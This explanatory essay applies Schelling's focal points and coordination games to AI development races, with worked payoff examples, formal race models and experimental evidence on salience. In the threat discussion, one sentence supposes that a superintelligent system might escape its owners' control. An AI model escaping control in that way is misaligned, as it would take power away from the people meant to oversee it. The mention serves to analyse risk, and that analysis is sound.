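# Credible Focal Points for Collective Action on AI Risks and Benefits

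## Focal points, coordination games and common knowledge

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an outcome that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. They usually expect this because the outcome is salient, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives in a way that each can expect the others to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how people match their choices when they cannot talk to one another, and why so many negotiations end at a round number, an old border or an even split.

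Focal points matter for AI because the companies and states that develop it often face choices whose merits depend on what their rivals do. A company may be willing to test a system for longer before release, or to avoid developing a dangerous capability, only if its rivals do the same. Companies and states must also agree on how to divide AI's gains, and many divisions might be acceptable to all of them. A treaty, technical standard, numerical limit or public pledge can serve as a focal point by giving everyone the same expectation of what the others will do. It is credible when actors have good reason to expect the others to follow it, given their incentives and what they can observe.

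### Schelling's questions

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a place to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on without end. They still have a good chance of finding each other if the store has a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

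Schelling put a set of puzzles of this kind to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In the best known, you must meet someone in New York City on a given day. You have no agreed place or hour and no way of communicating, and the other person has the same instructions. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Other puzzles gave these results:

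| Task (players win if their answers match) | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote with the majority on a second ballot | The candidate who had led by one vote | 20 of 22 |

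Two people who tick squares at random will match one time in sixteen, while two people from Schelling's sample would both have ticked the corner about one time in three. That is a large gap, although his questionnaires were informal and controlled experiments came later.

Grand Central is no better a meeting place than a hotel lobby. Schelling explained why people chose it in an interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling* (2005). Many of the respondents were Yale students in the 1950s, when most New England students attended men's or women's colleges. Couples often met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. When he asked later students, they almost never chose Grand Central. A focal point therefore depends on who is choosing and what they know about each other, so actors with little shared history may have trouble finding one.

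Prominence is also not enough if several things share it. Schelling gave some respondents a map with one house and many crossroads, and asked them to imagine parachuting in and having to find a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. When the map had many houses and a single crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

Schelling also tested whether people could coordinate when their interests diverged. In one game, two players each named heads or tails. If both said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both said tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 A players and 15 of the 22 B players chose heads. About two-thirds of the B players therefore chose the smaller prize, apparently because they expected A to say heads and would get nothing if they didn't match.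 The conflict did reduce coordination somewhat. A randomly drawn A and B would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in the version where both earned the same.

A suggestion from outside could settle such a game. In another puzzle, one person has lost $16 and another has found it, and they keep what they claim only if their claims total no more than $16. A mediator with no power over them proposes $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen respondents wrote the mediator's figures. Extra information could also destroy a focal point. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to split a $25 tax bill without talking, 12 of 16 respondents chose shares proportional to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most respondents chose an even split.

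Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk to each other, as AI companies and governments can. In most negotiations, both sides would accept any outcome within some range rather than have no deal, and each suspects this of the other. Whatever is proposed within that range, at least one side could still be pushed to concede more. The talks can end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. Arguments on the merits may not single out such a point, but a conspicuous number can. Governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on a flat 1% of gross national product. Schelling added that this was also the formula the United States preferred, which suggests that a powerful party can gain a lot by choosing what stands out.

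### Equilibria and three kinds of game

Schelling taught through examples and criticized the formal game theory of his day, though Myerson (2009) credits him with a great influence on its later methods. The philosopher David Lewis turned many of these examples into definitions in *Convention* (1969). An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. All the participants in an equilibrium may still wish they were in a different one.

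A coordination game has several equilibria, and people do best by matching their choices. One of Lewis's examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. They can reconnect if they follow the same rule, whether it is that the original caller calls back or that the other person does.

An assurance game, or stag hunt, is a coordination game in which joint restraint is best for all, but anyone who holds back alone does worse than if they had not. In the traditional version, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, while a hunter who deserts can catch a rabbit and eat badly. If even one deserts, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. Each hunter should stay only if confident that all the others will.

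In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cooperated. The game theorist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of a common field, where every herder has a reason to let his animals overgraze even if the rest hold back. He argues that solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing what people want to do, for instance with penalties, whereas in a coordination game people already want to cooperate if the others will, so changing their expectations is enough.

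### A worked example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to restrain development of a risky AI capability or race for it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). The same holds for B, so this is an assurance game with two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Both companies prefer joint restraint, but that preference alone does not guarantee it.

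Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will restrain. If A restrains, its expected payoff is 4*p*. If A races, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when

4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

If A thinks B is 50% likely to restrain, it expects 2 from restraining and 2.5 from racing, so it races, although it would much prefer that neither did. If A thinks B is 80% likely to restrain, it expects 3.2 from restraining and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only A's belief about B has changed. Focal points work by changing such beliefs. If a public event raises each company's estimate that the other will restrain from 50% to 80%, the outcome can move from the equilibrium where both race to the one where both restrain, without a fine, a subsidy or any new technology.

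More actors make this harder. Suppose there are six, and restraint succeeds only if all six restrain. Each actor must then believe there is more than a 2/3 chance that all five others will restrain. If it gives each of them the same probability *q* and treats their decisions as independent, it needs *q*⁵ > 2/3, so *q* must exceed about 92%. A probability of 90% for each is too low, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

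Lewis gave an extreme example of the same point. A millionaire offers to share out his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but he keeps whatever he receives if even one does not. Lewis thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay, and a simple calculation supports him. If the fortune is $1 million, each man stakes $10 to gain $1,000, so he needs only a 1% chance that all the others will pay. But for the chance to be even that high, he must be about 99.5% sure of each of the 999 others.

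The independence assumption matters a lot here. If all six companies would respond to one signal in the same way, restraining or racing together, then confidence of 2/3 in the group is enough again. A single, widely visible focal point is valuable partly because it ties the decisions together, so that doubts about the separate actors no longer compound.

The example also shows when a focal point stops working. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, A must be 80% confident that B will restrain, up from 67%, for restraint to be worthwhile. At 4, A is indifferent even if it is certain that B will restrain. At 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A prefers racing whether B races (2 against 0) or restrains (5 against 4), so no belief about B will change its choice. Much of the disagreement about cooperation on AI concerns whether racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint.

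Even when the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 3, a company that has decided to race still gains by persuading its rival to restrain, because it gets only 2 if both race. Sincere and insincere companies therefore have the same reason to promise restraint, so a promise alone should not much change anyone's estimate of how likely a company is to keep it.

### Common knowledge

A's estimate of what B will do depends on B's estimate of what A will do, because both face the same payoffs. Suppose a go-between privately tells A that B is ready to show restraint if A does. A still doesn't know whether B has heard the same about A, or whether B knows that A has been told. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

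Chwe illustrates common knowledge with two co-workers riding home at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and come for a drink. Each cares mainly about the other's company and will get off only if the other does. If both hear the shout but one cannot tell whether the other heard it, that one stays on. If one sees the other look up but is not sure the other noticed being seen, staying on is still the safe choice. If their eyes meet, each knows that the other heard, each knows that the other knows this, and so on, so they get off.

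A public announcement can change what people do even when everyone already knows what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a puzzle about a barbecue. Suppose exactly two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy face is clean. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, realised who the cook meant, and wiped at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have concluded anything from the other's failure to move.

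Governments can exploit the difference between what everybody knows and what is common knowledge. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, major riots followed. Later, as Chwe recounts, the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice the change but did not know how many others had. Public safety commitments can help AI companies coordinate by creating common knowledge. If six companies each send a commitment privately to a regulator, each has much less reason to rely on the other five than if they had all signed the same commitment in public.

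Whether people need common knowledge in the strict sense is disputed. Lewis made it part of his definition of a convention, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among those who reject that requirement. Strict common knowledge involves endless levels of knowing what others know, which is a lot to expect of a large population. Game theorists have developed weaker substitutes that require only confidence at each level. This is enough for the two-company example, provided that each company has confidence above two-thirds and is similarly confident that the other does too.

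### Norms, laws and contracts

Norms also keep behaviour regular, but unlike focal points they include a judgment about how people ought to behave, and usually some readiness to punish those who do otherwise. Lewis expected conventions to become norms over time, because someone who breaks a convention frustrates what others expect and want, and will meet reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could in principle all keep to a convention without thinking that anyone was obliged to. She also gave an example of a norm that few people follow: a social circle may hold that guests should send a thank-you note after a dinner party, even though hardly anyone still does. Nobody can use such a norm to predict what others will do, and a norm against dangerous AI research could end up the same way.

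Laws often become focal points, because they are public and usually only one applies to a given situation, but not always. When every driver expects the others to exceed the speed limit a little, for example, drivers converge on a speed somewhere above the limit.

An enforced contract changes the payoffs directly. Take the version of the example in which racing alone yields 5 and no focal point can help, and suppose a court fines each company 3 units for racing. Racing alone now yields 2 and joint racing yields −1, so restraint is better whatever the other company does, and neither company needs to predict the other's choice. Weaker enforcement can combine with a focal point. In the original game, where racing alone yields 3, a fine of 1 lowers the confidence a company needs in the other's restraint from two-thirds to one-third.

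Often no court can fine a state for breaking an agreement. Chwe observes that sanctions are also a coordination problem, because a person usually wants to help punish an offender only if others will. Countries that threaten to cut off a treaty-breaker's chips or trade must each expect the others to follow through. So even an agreement that relies on penalties may need a focal point for when to punish.

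### How the idea entered AI governance

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. Dafoe worried most about a technology race, which he defined by its large gains from relative advantage, because developers may give up caution to get ahead. But he described the race as an equilibrium, which leaves open the possibility of a better one. He argued that if people could design a model of AI governance that was appealing, realistic, robust and self-enforcing, it could serve as a beacon to "guide us out of a rivalrous equilibrium". They would then still have to work out the steps from the present to a future that everyone already found attractive.

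This argument depends mostly on the arrangement being "self-enforcing", meaning that once it is in place, nobody gains by leaving it. A vivid public description cannot create such an arrangement where none exists, but if one does exist, describing it may be a large part of achieving it. Dafoe accordingly wanted a simple and broadly appealing vision of what cooperation would bring. He also suggested that it may be easier to commit to sharing wealth now, while nobody knows who will hold it.

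Dafoe described four kinds of international body that might help. The most modest is a safety agency that sets and administers standards, and he thought such an agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger body, modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violations. A third could itself enforce cooperation, and a fourth would control the dangerous technology directly.

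He called the safety agency crucial because it would create common knowledge of what counts as compliance. Suppose a company stops training larger models but keeps improving the ones it has. One rival might see this as restraint and another as disguised racing, and both could be sincere. The payoff table gives "restrains" a fixed meaning, but in practice someone has to define it before anyone can form expectations about whether others will restrain themselves. An agency can provide that definition even if it has no power to punish.

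Dafoe also offered six conjectures about when cooperation on transformative AI is more likely. The middle column relates each to the worked example.

| Condition | Effect in the two-company example | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The parties see a strong shared interest in agreement, and little return from going it alone | Raises the 4 for joint restraint or lowers the 2 for joint racing | Could be favourable, if they come to see existential risk in racing and great benefits in cooperating |
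| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Raises the initial estimate that the other will restrain | Fairly favourable: China and the West were on better terms than the parties to other arms races |
| 3. They agree on what an agreement should look like, which is easier if it is simple, appealing and stable | Fixes what "restrain" means | Unfavourable |
| 4. Compliance is easy, quick and public to verify | Lets each side correct its estimate, and know that the other can too | Unfavourable, though technical work might help |
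| 5. A defection by the other side does limited harm, for instance because it would take a long time to pay off | Raises the 0 for restraining alone | Unfavourable, though technical work might help |
| 6. Other incentives to defect are low | Lowers the 3 for racing alone | Unfavourable |

A well-chosen standard or limit can plausibly improve trust, agreement on what counts as compliance, and public verification, all of which affect beliefs. The size of the stakes, the harm from someone else's defection and the temptation to defect are payoffs, which a focal point does not change. Dafoe judged AI unpromising on two of these three payoffs. He hoped that a clear picture of the benefits would persuade rivals that squabbling over relative gains was foolish. A state that values being ahead for its own sake may disagree, and its payoff from racing alone could well be above 4.

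## Is restraint in AI development a coordination problem?

The case for using focal points to restrain AI development has three premises:

1. Joint restraint is an equilibrium. If each developer expects the others to hold back, none gains by racing.
2. Developers fail to reach this equilibrium because they do not trust one another to hold back.
3. A focal point would give them that trust.

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma races regardless of what it expects its rivals to do, so the other two premises matter only if the first is true. Many defenders of racing think the first is false. One, quoted in the 2026 online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

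### Models of an AI race

An early formal model gives the defenders of racing some support. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth between 0 and 1, depending on what the paper calls enmity. At full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

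With two teams at full enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Knowledge raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors also raise the risk in most cases. With five teams instead of two, the risk when no team knows any team's capability rises from zero to 60%, and halving the enmity lowers it to 20%.

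For each set of conditions, Armstrong and colleagues find a single equilibrium, so there is no safer equilibrium for a focal point to pick out. The teams could reduce the risk by merging or by becoming less hostile to each other, but both would change the payoffs. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. A team with full enmity that expects to lose would therefore be no worse off if a disaster happened instead.

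The result on information complicates efforts to build trust through openness, because an inspection that proves a rival is keeping its word may also reveal how close behind the rival is. But more openness need not always be harmful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation in a technology race.

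Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organization RAND, also built a model of their own, in which the payoffs determine whether there is a second equilibrium. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to get there receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. When either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers dangers such as war and loss of control. By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country therefore gains

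(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game, in which joint caution and joint acceleration are both equilibria. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 3, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to.

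Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them, so countries also care about what they earn before it arrives. Cooperation is easier if caution earns more than acceleration during those rounds. But acceleration seems more likely to earn more for companies that sell AI, in which case a distant AGI makes restraint harder because there are more rounds of profit to give up. Suppose that accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 per round in the example above. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, a fixed policy of joint caution is stable only when *c* exceeds 2.5. If the chance is 10%, *c* must exceed 6.5. Threats can help. If one country's acceleration would make the other accelerate for good, each has to weigh a brief advantage against a long race, though this requires that they can detect acceleration. *Equilibrium Strategies on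 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, also finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The paper starts from two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

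In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is 11% confident that the other will, whereas the companies in the earlier example needed to be 67% confident. If that is right, even a weak focal point could be enough to get both states to hold back. But the low figure depends on valuing mutual restraint five times as much as winning alone, which is plausible only for states that want little besides security. A government that also hopes to dominate its rivals would value winning more, and leaders who expect to control the system themselves may not mind the concentration of power.

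Even a state that cares only about survival may race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build. But if an agreement lowered its estimate for China from 20% to 5%, it should hold back, so in this case mistrust causes the race.

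*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard with different incentives, and for a catastrophe that is far worse than losing the race. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model has four "worlds", and a focal point would be useful in only one of them.

| World | What the two states do | What a focal point could change |
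|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing looks suicidal | Nothing, as neither needs reassurance |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | It could lead them to pause together |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake | Nothing, as the laggard would exploit the pause |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe | Nothing, unless the payoffs change |

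Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing because more people see superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters, expert surveys and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence has less bearing on the beliefs of the presidents and chief executives who would have to stop.

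### How beliefs about danger decide the game

This example is illustrative and does not come from any of these models. Two developers are competing for a prize worth 1. If both show restraint, they share it and get 0.5 each. If only one races, it causes a disaster with probability *d*, and nobody gets anything. If there is no disaster, it has a 90% chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff from racing is 0.9(1 − *d*). Joint restraint is stable when this is less than 0.5, which means *d* must be above about 44%.

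Few people think the risk is that high. But a disaster that merely destroyed the prize would be a mild one. If it also costs each developer 1, the lone racer expects 0.9(1 − *d*) − *d*, and joint restraint is stable when *d* is above about 21%. More generally, if a disaster costs each developer an extra *L*, joint restraint is stable when

*d* > 0.4 / (0.9 + *L*).

| Extra cost of a disaster to each developer | Joint restraint is stable if the risk exceeds |
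|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

Two developers who agree on the probability of disaster can still be playing different games if one sees disaster as a failed investment and the other sees it as the loss of everything it values.

Even when joint restraint is stable, the developers must trust each other enough to choose it. Suppose that a disaster costs each of them an extra 1, that each is equally likely to win if both race, and that the probability of disaster is the same whether one or both race. At a 20% risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. At 25%, each will choose restraint if it is at least 80% confident that the other will. The required confidence falls to 62% at a 30% risk and 27% at a 50% risk. Evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and further evidence can lower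 the amount of trust that the developers need.

Both A and B have to be convinced of the danger, though. If A puts the risk at 15% and B puts it at 30%, A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but if B knows A's view, it will race too. A focal point can't help them until A changes its mind about the danger.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar point with a game in which building a weapon costs 1 and a sole builder takes 10 from the other player. Without any danger, this is an ordinary arms race, and each player should build. Grace adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, costing both players 10. With that risk, each player should do whatever the other does. The same payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45% and an assurance game between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, a player should not build even if the other does,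 and good information is enough to prevent a race without any agreement.

### The case against joint restraint

Even someone who puts the risk of disaster at 5% should favour joint restraint in the illustrative example if a disaster would be at least seven times as bad as the prize is good, as human extinction presumably would be. But this will not persuade people who think the estimate has no basis. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond to the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can currently conceive of. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is fair, but it gives no reason to put the probability at 20% instead of 1%, and which game fits the situation can depend on that difference.

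Others accept that there is some danger but think delay would do too much harm. Grace lists several of their reasons: people alive today might die before AI can extend their lives, advanced AI might reduce other risks to humanity, and slower progress now might lead to more abrupt progress later. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), which favours an internationally coordinated halt, lists the slower arrival of AI's benefits among the halt's drawbacks.

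To include such losses in the example, suppose that restraint shrinks the prize by a fifth, so that each developer gets 0.4, and that a disaster still subtracts an extra 1 from each developer's payoff. The risk needed for joint restraint to be stable then rises from 21% to 26%. If the risk is below about 7%, both developers are better off when both race than when both restrain, so the race would not be a coordination failure, and a focal point for restraint would make both of them worse off.

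Some objections to restraint in AI development apply even if all sides hold back, while others apply only if one side does so alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The first two drawbacks would remain even if every country stopped, but China would gain an advantage only if it continued.

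A further objection is that whoever is ahead has too much to gain from racing. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that acceleration is plausibly the best choice whatever rivals do. If rivals hold back, a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, a developer that holds back may not survive. Dasdan still thinks joint restraint would leave everyone better off, including the likely winner, because an uncontrolled system would endanger the winner as much as anyone else, no one can be sure of winning, and rivals may soon copy or steal whatever the winner builds. These points support joint restraint over a general race, but they do less to show that the leader would prefer joint restraint to racing alone, which a stable agreement requires.

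Giving the leader a larger share of the prize can persuade it to hold back but make the follower defect. In the version of the example where a disaster adds a loss of 1, suppose that joint restraint gives the leader 0.7 of the prize and the follower 0.3. If either would still have a 90% chance of winning by racing alone, the leader now prefers restraint when the risk of disaster exceeds 11%, but the follower does so only when it exceeds 32%.

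Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. The same AI models have both military and economic value. Inspectors can observe large computing facilities but not much of the software. Leading in AI brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons bring disgrace. Armies that gave up chemical weapons could fall back on conventional ones, but AI has no close substitute. There may also be less time. Arms control treaties came decades after the weapons were first used, but Dasdan thinks rules for transformative AI would have to be in place before anyone deploys it.

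These ratings are Dasdan's qualitative judgments. Several, such as the difficulty of inspecting software, concern how hard an agreement would be to enforce, but rivals may still want an agreement that is hard to enforce. Dasdan also acknowledges that the argument does not establish in general that racing is best whatever others do, and notes that the RAND model yields a prisoner's dilemma only for some parameter values. So the first premise of the case for focal points holds only under some beliefs about AI, and governments and companies differ in their beliefs.

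### "We must beat China"

In an assurance game, joint racing is also an equilibrium, and people can converge on it just as they can on restraint. It has some advantages as a focal point, because nobody has to define what counts as racing or trust anyone else. In the earlier two-company example, a company would race if it thought there was more than a one-third chance that its rival would.

A slogan such as "we must beat China" can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose the United States and China face the payoffs in that example, and each holds back because it is 75% confident that the other will. American officials then announce that the two countries are in a race and that the United States intends to win. Chinese leaders lower their estimate of American restraint to 60% and start to race, which convinces the Americans that they were right. Each government is responding sensibly to what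 it sees, and the payoffs have not changed. If the United States also tries to slow China down, for instance by restricting its access to chips, Chinese leaders have more reason to see AI as a matter of national survival.

Announcements of an AI race are common in American politics. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They doubt that the race these statements describe has begun, because China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by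 US-associated actors". They warn that China may nevertheless feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

The evidence on China is mixed. In September 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plans are not a national programme, but a government could be racing without announcing it.

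Defenders of the slogan are not persuaded, partly because the United States may find out too late if it waits for proof that China is racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a defender of racing who argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. The loser of an AI race cannot build its own system afterwards and retaliate, he or she argues, so there is no mutually assured destruction. On this view, the slogan merely describes a race that the payoffs cause.

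Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered a different defence in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would actually use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration is interested in doing so. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the lead being large. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and very few when a rival is close behind.

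Declaring an AI race with China could cause one if the two countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. If racing is best whatever China does, avoiding the declaration would not prevent a race, and making it does little extra harm. A government that is unsure which situation it is in therefore has reason not to declare a race, unless it needs to do so to win money and public support for its own AI programme.

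A government can also prepare to compete while offering to hold back if its rivals do. Katzke and Futerman suggest such a conditional commitment, but they put more weight on verification because they doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Either side could make the offer. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, then China is in a great position to propose that both slow down. An American refusal might mean that the United States prefers winning to mutual restraint, or only that it did not believe the offer.

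## When people converge and when they fail to: the experiments

When rivals fail to hold back together, outsiders can rarely tell whether the rivals mistrusted each other or preferred to race. Laboratory experiments reduce this uncertainty because the experimenters set the payoffs, so they know whether a group in a bad equilibrium had a better one available. They can also change one feature of a game at a time and see which changes help people coordinate.

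### Picking and matching

Schelling's questionnaires did not show how much of the agreement came from people thinking about one another. If most people prefer heads to tails, two strangers will often both say heads without considering what the other will say. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people pick when they can choose freely with what they pick when they are trying to match a partner. Those trying to match converged more. For example, someone free to name any year might name the year they were born, but someone trying to match a stranger will look for a year the stranger would also think of, such as the current one.

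A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994), uses games whose equilibria differ only in the labels on the choices. Because the payoffs don't favor any one label, players can do better than chance only if they share an idea of which label stands out.

Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) added a guessing task between picking and matching. The same people picked a label, guessed what another picker had chosen, and then tried to match a partner, with no feedback until the end. The researchers wanted to separate two ways of finding a focal point. People may guess what others like and go along with it, or they may ask which rule would work best if both players followed it, which economists call team reasoning. The results gave some support to both. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*,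 doubt that the design separates the two cleanly, because people may like the labels that stand out, and may expect a picker to choose differently from someone who is trying to match.

### How ten cents can undo a focal point

In a pure coordination game, neither player cares which answer they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when players do care, even slightly. In an unpaid pilot, they asked people to imagine meeting a partner at either the world-famous Sears Tower in Chicago or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When meeting at either place was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get an extra dollar for meeting at the Sears Tower and the other an extra dollar for meeting at the AT&T Building, only about 60% did. When the extra amount was $10, about half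 did.

Crawford and colleagues then ran a version for real money in university classes. Each student chose X or Y once, without knowing who their partner was, and earned nothing unless the two choices matched. They told both players all the payoffs. In the unequal versions, player 2 earned more if both chose X, and player 1 earned more, by the same amount, if both chose Y.

| Payoffs if both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Chance that a random pair matches |
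|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Two people who tossed coins would match half the time, so the students did worse than chance in all three unequal versions. When the difference was ten cents, they often failed to match because most players in both roles chose the outcome their partner preferred. When the difference was $1 or $5, they often failed because most players chose their own favourite.

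Crawford and colleagues explain this with a "level-k" model, in which people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose everyone assumes that an unthinking player would choose their own better-paying option 52% of the time. A player 1 who thinks one step ahead then expects player 2 to choose X 52% of the time. In the ten-cent version, choosing X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to player 1, and choosing Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45. Player 1 therefore chooses X, the option that pays player 2 more. In the one-dollar version, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so player 1 switches to Y. Player 2 reasons the same way, choosing Y in the ten-cent version and X in the one-dollar version, so the two fail to coordinate in both.

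Players who think two steps ahead expect this and do the opposite. If 70% of players think one step ahead and 30% think two, the model predicts that 70% of player 1s and 30% of player 2s will choose X in the ten-cent version, which is close to the actual 78% and 28%. But the explanation works only if the unthinking player's lean is between 50.5% and 54.5%, a narrow range that the researchers inferred from the same results it is supposed to explain.

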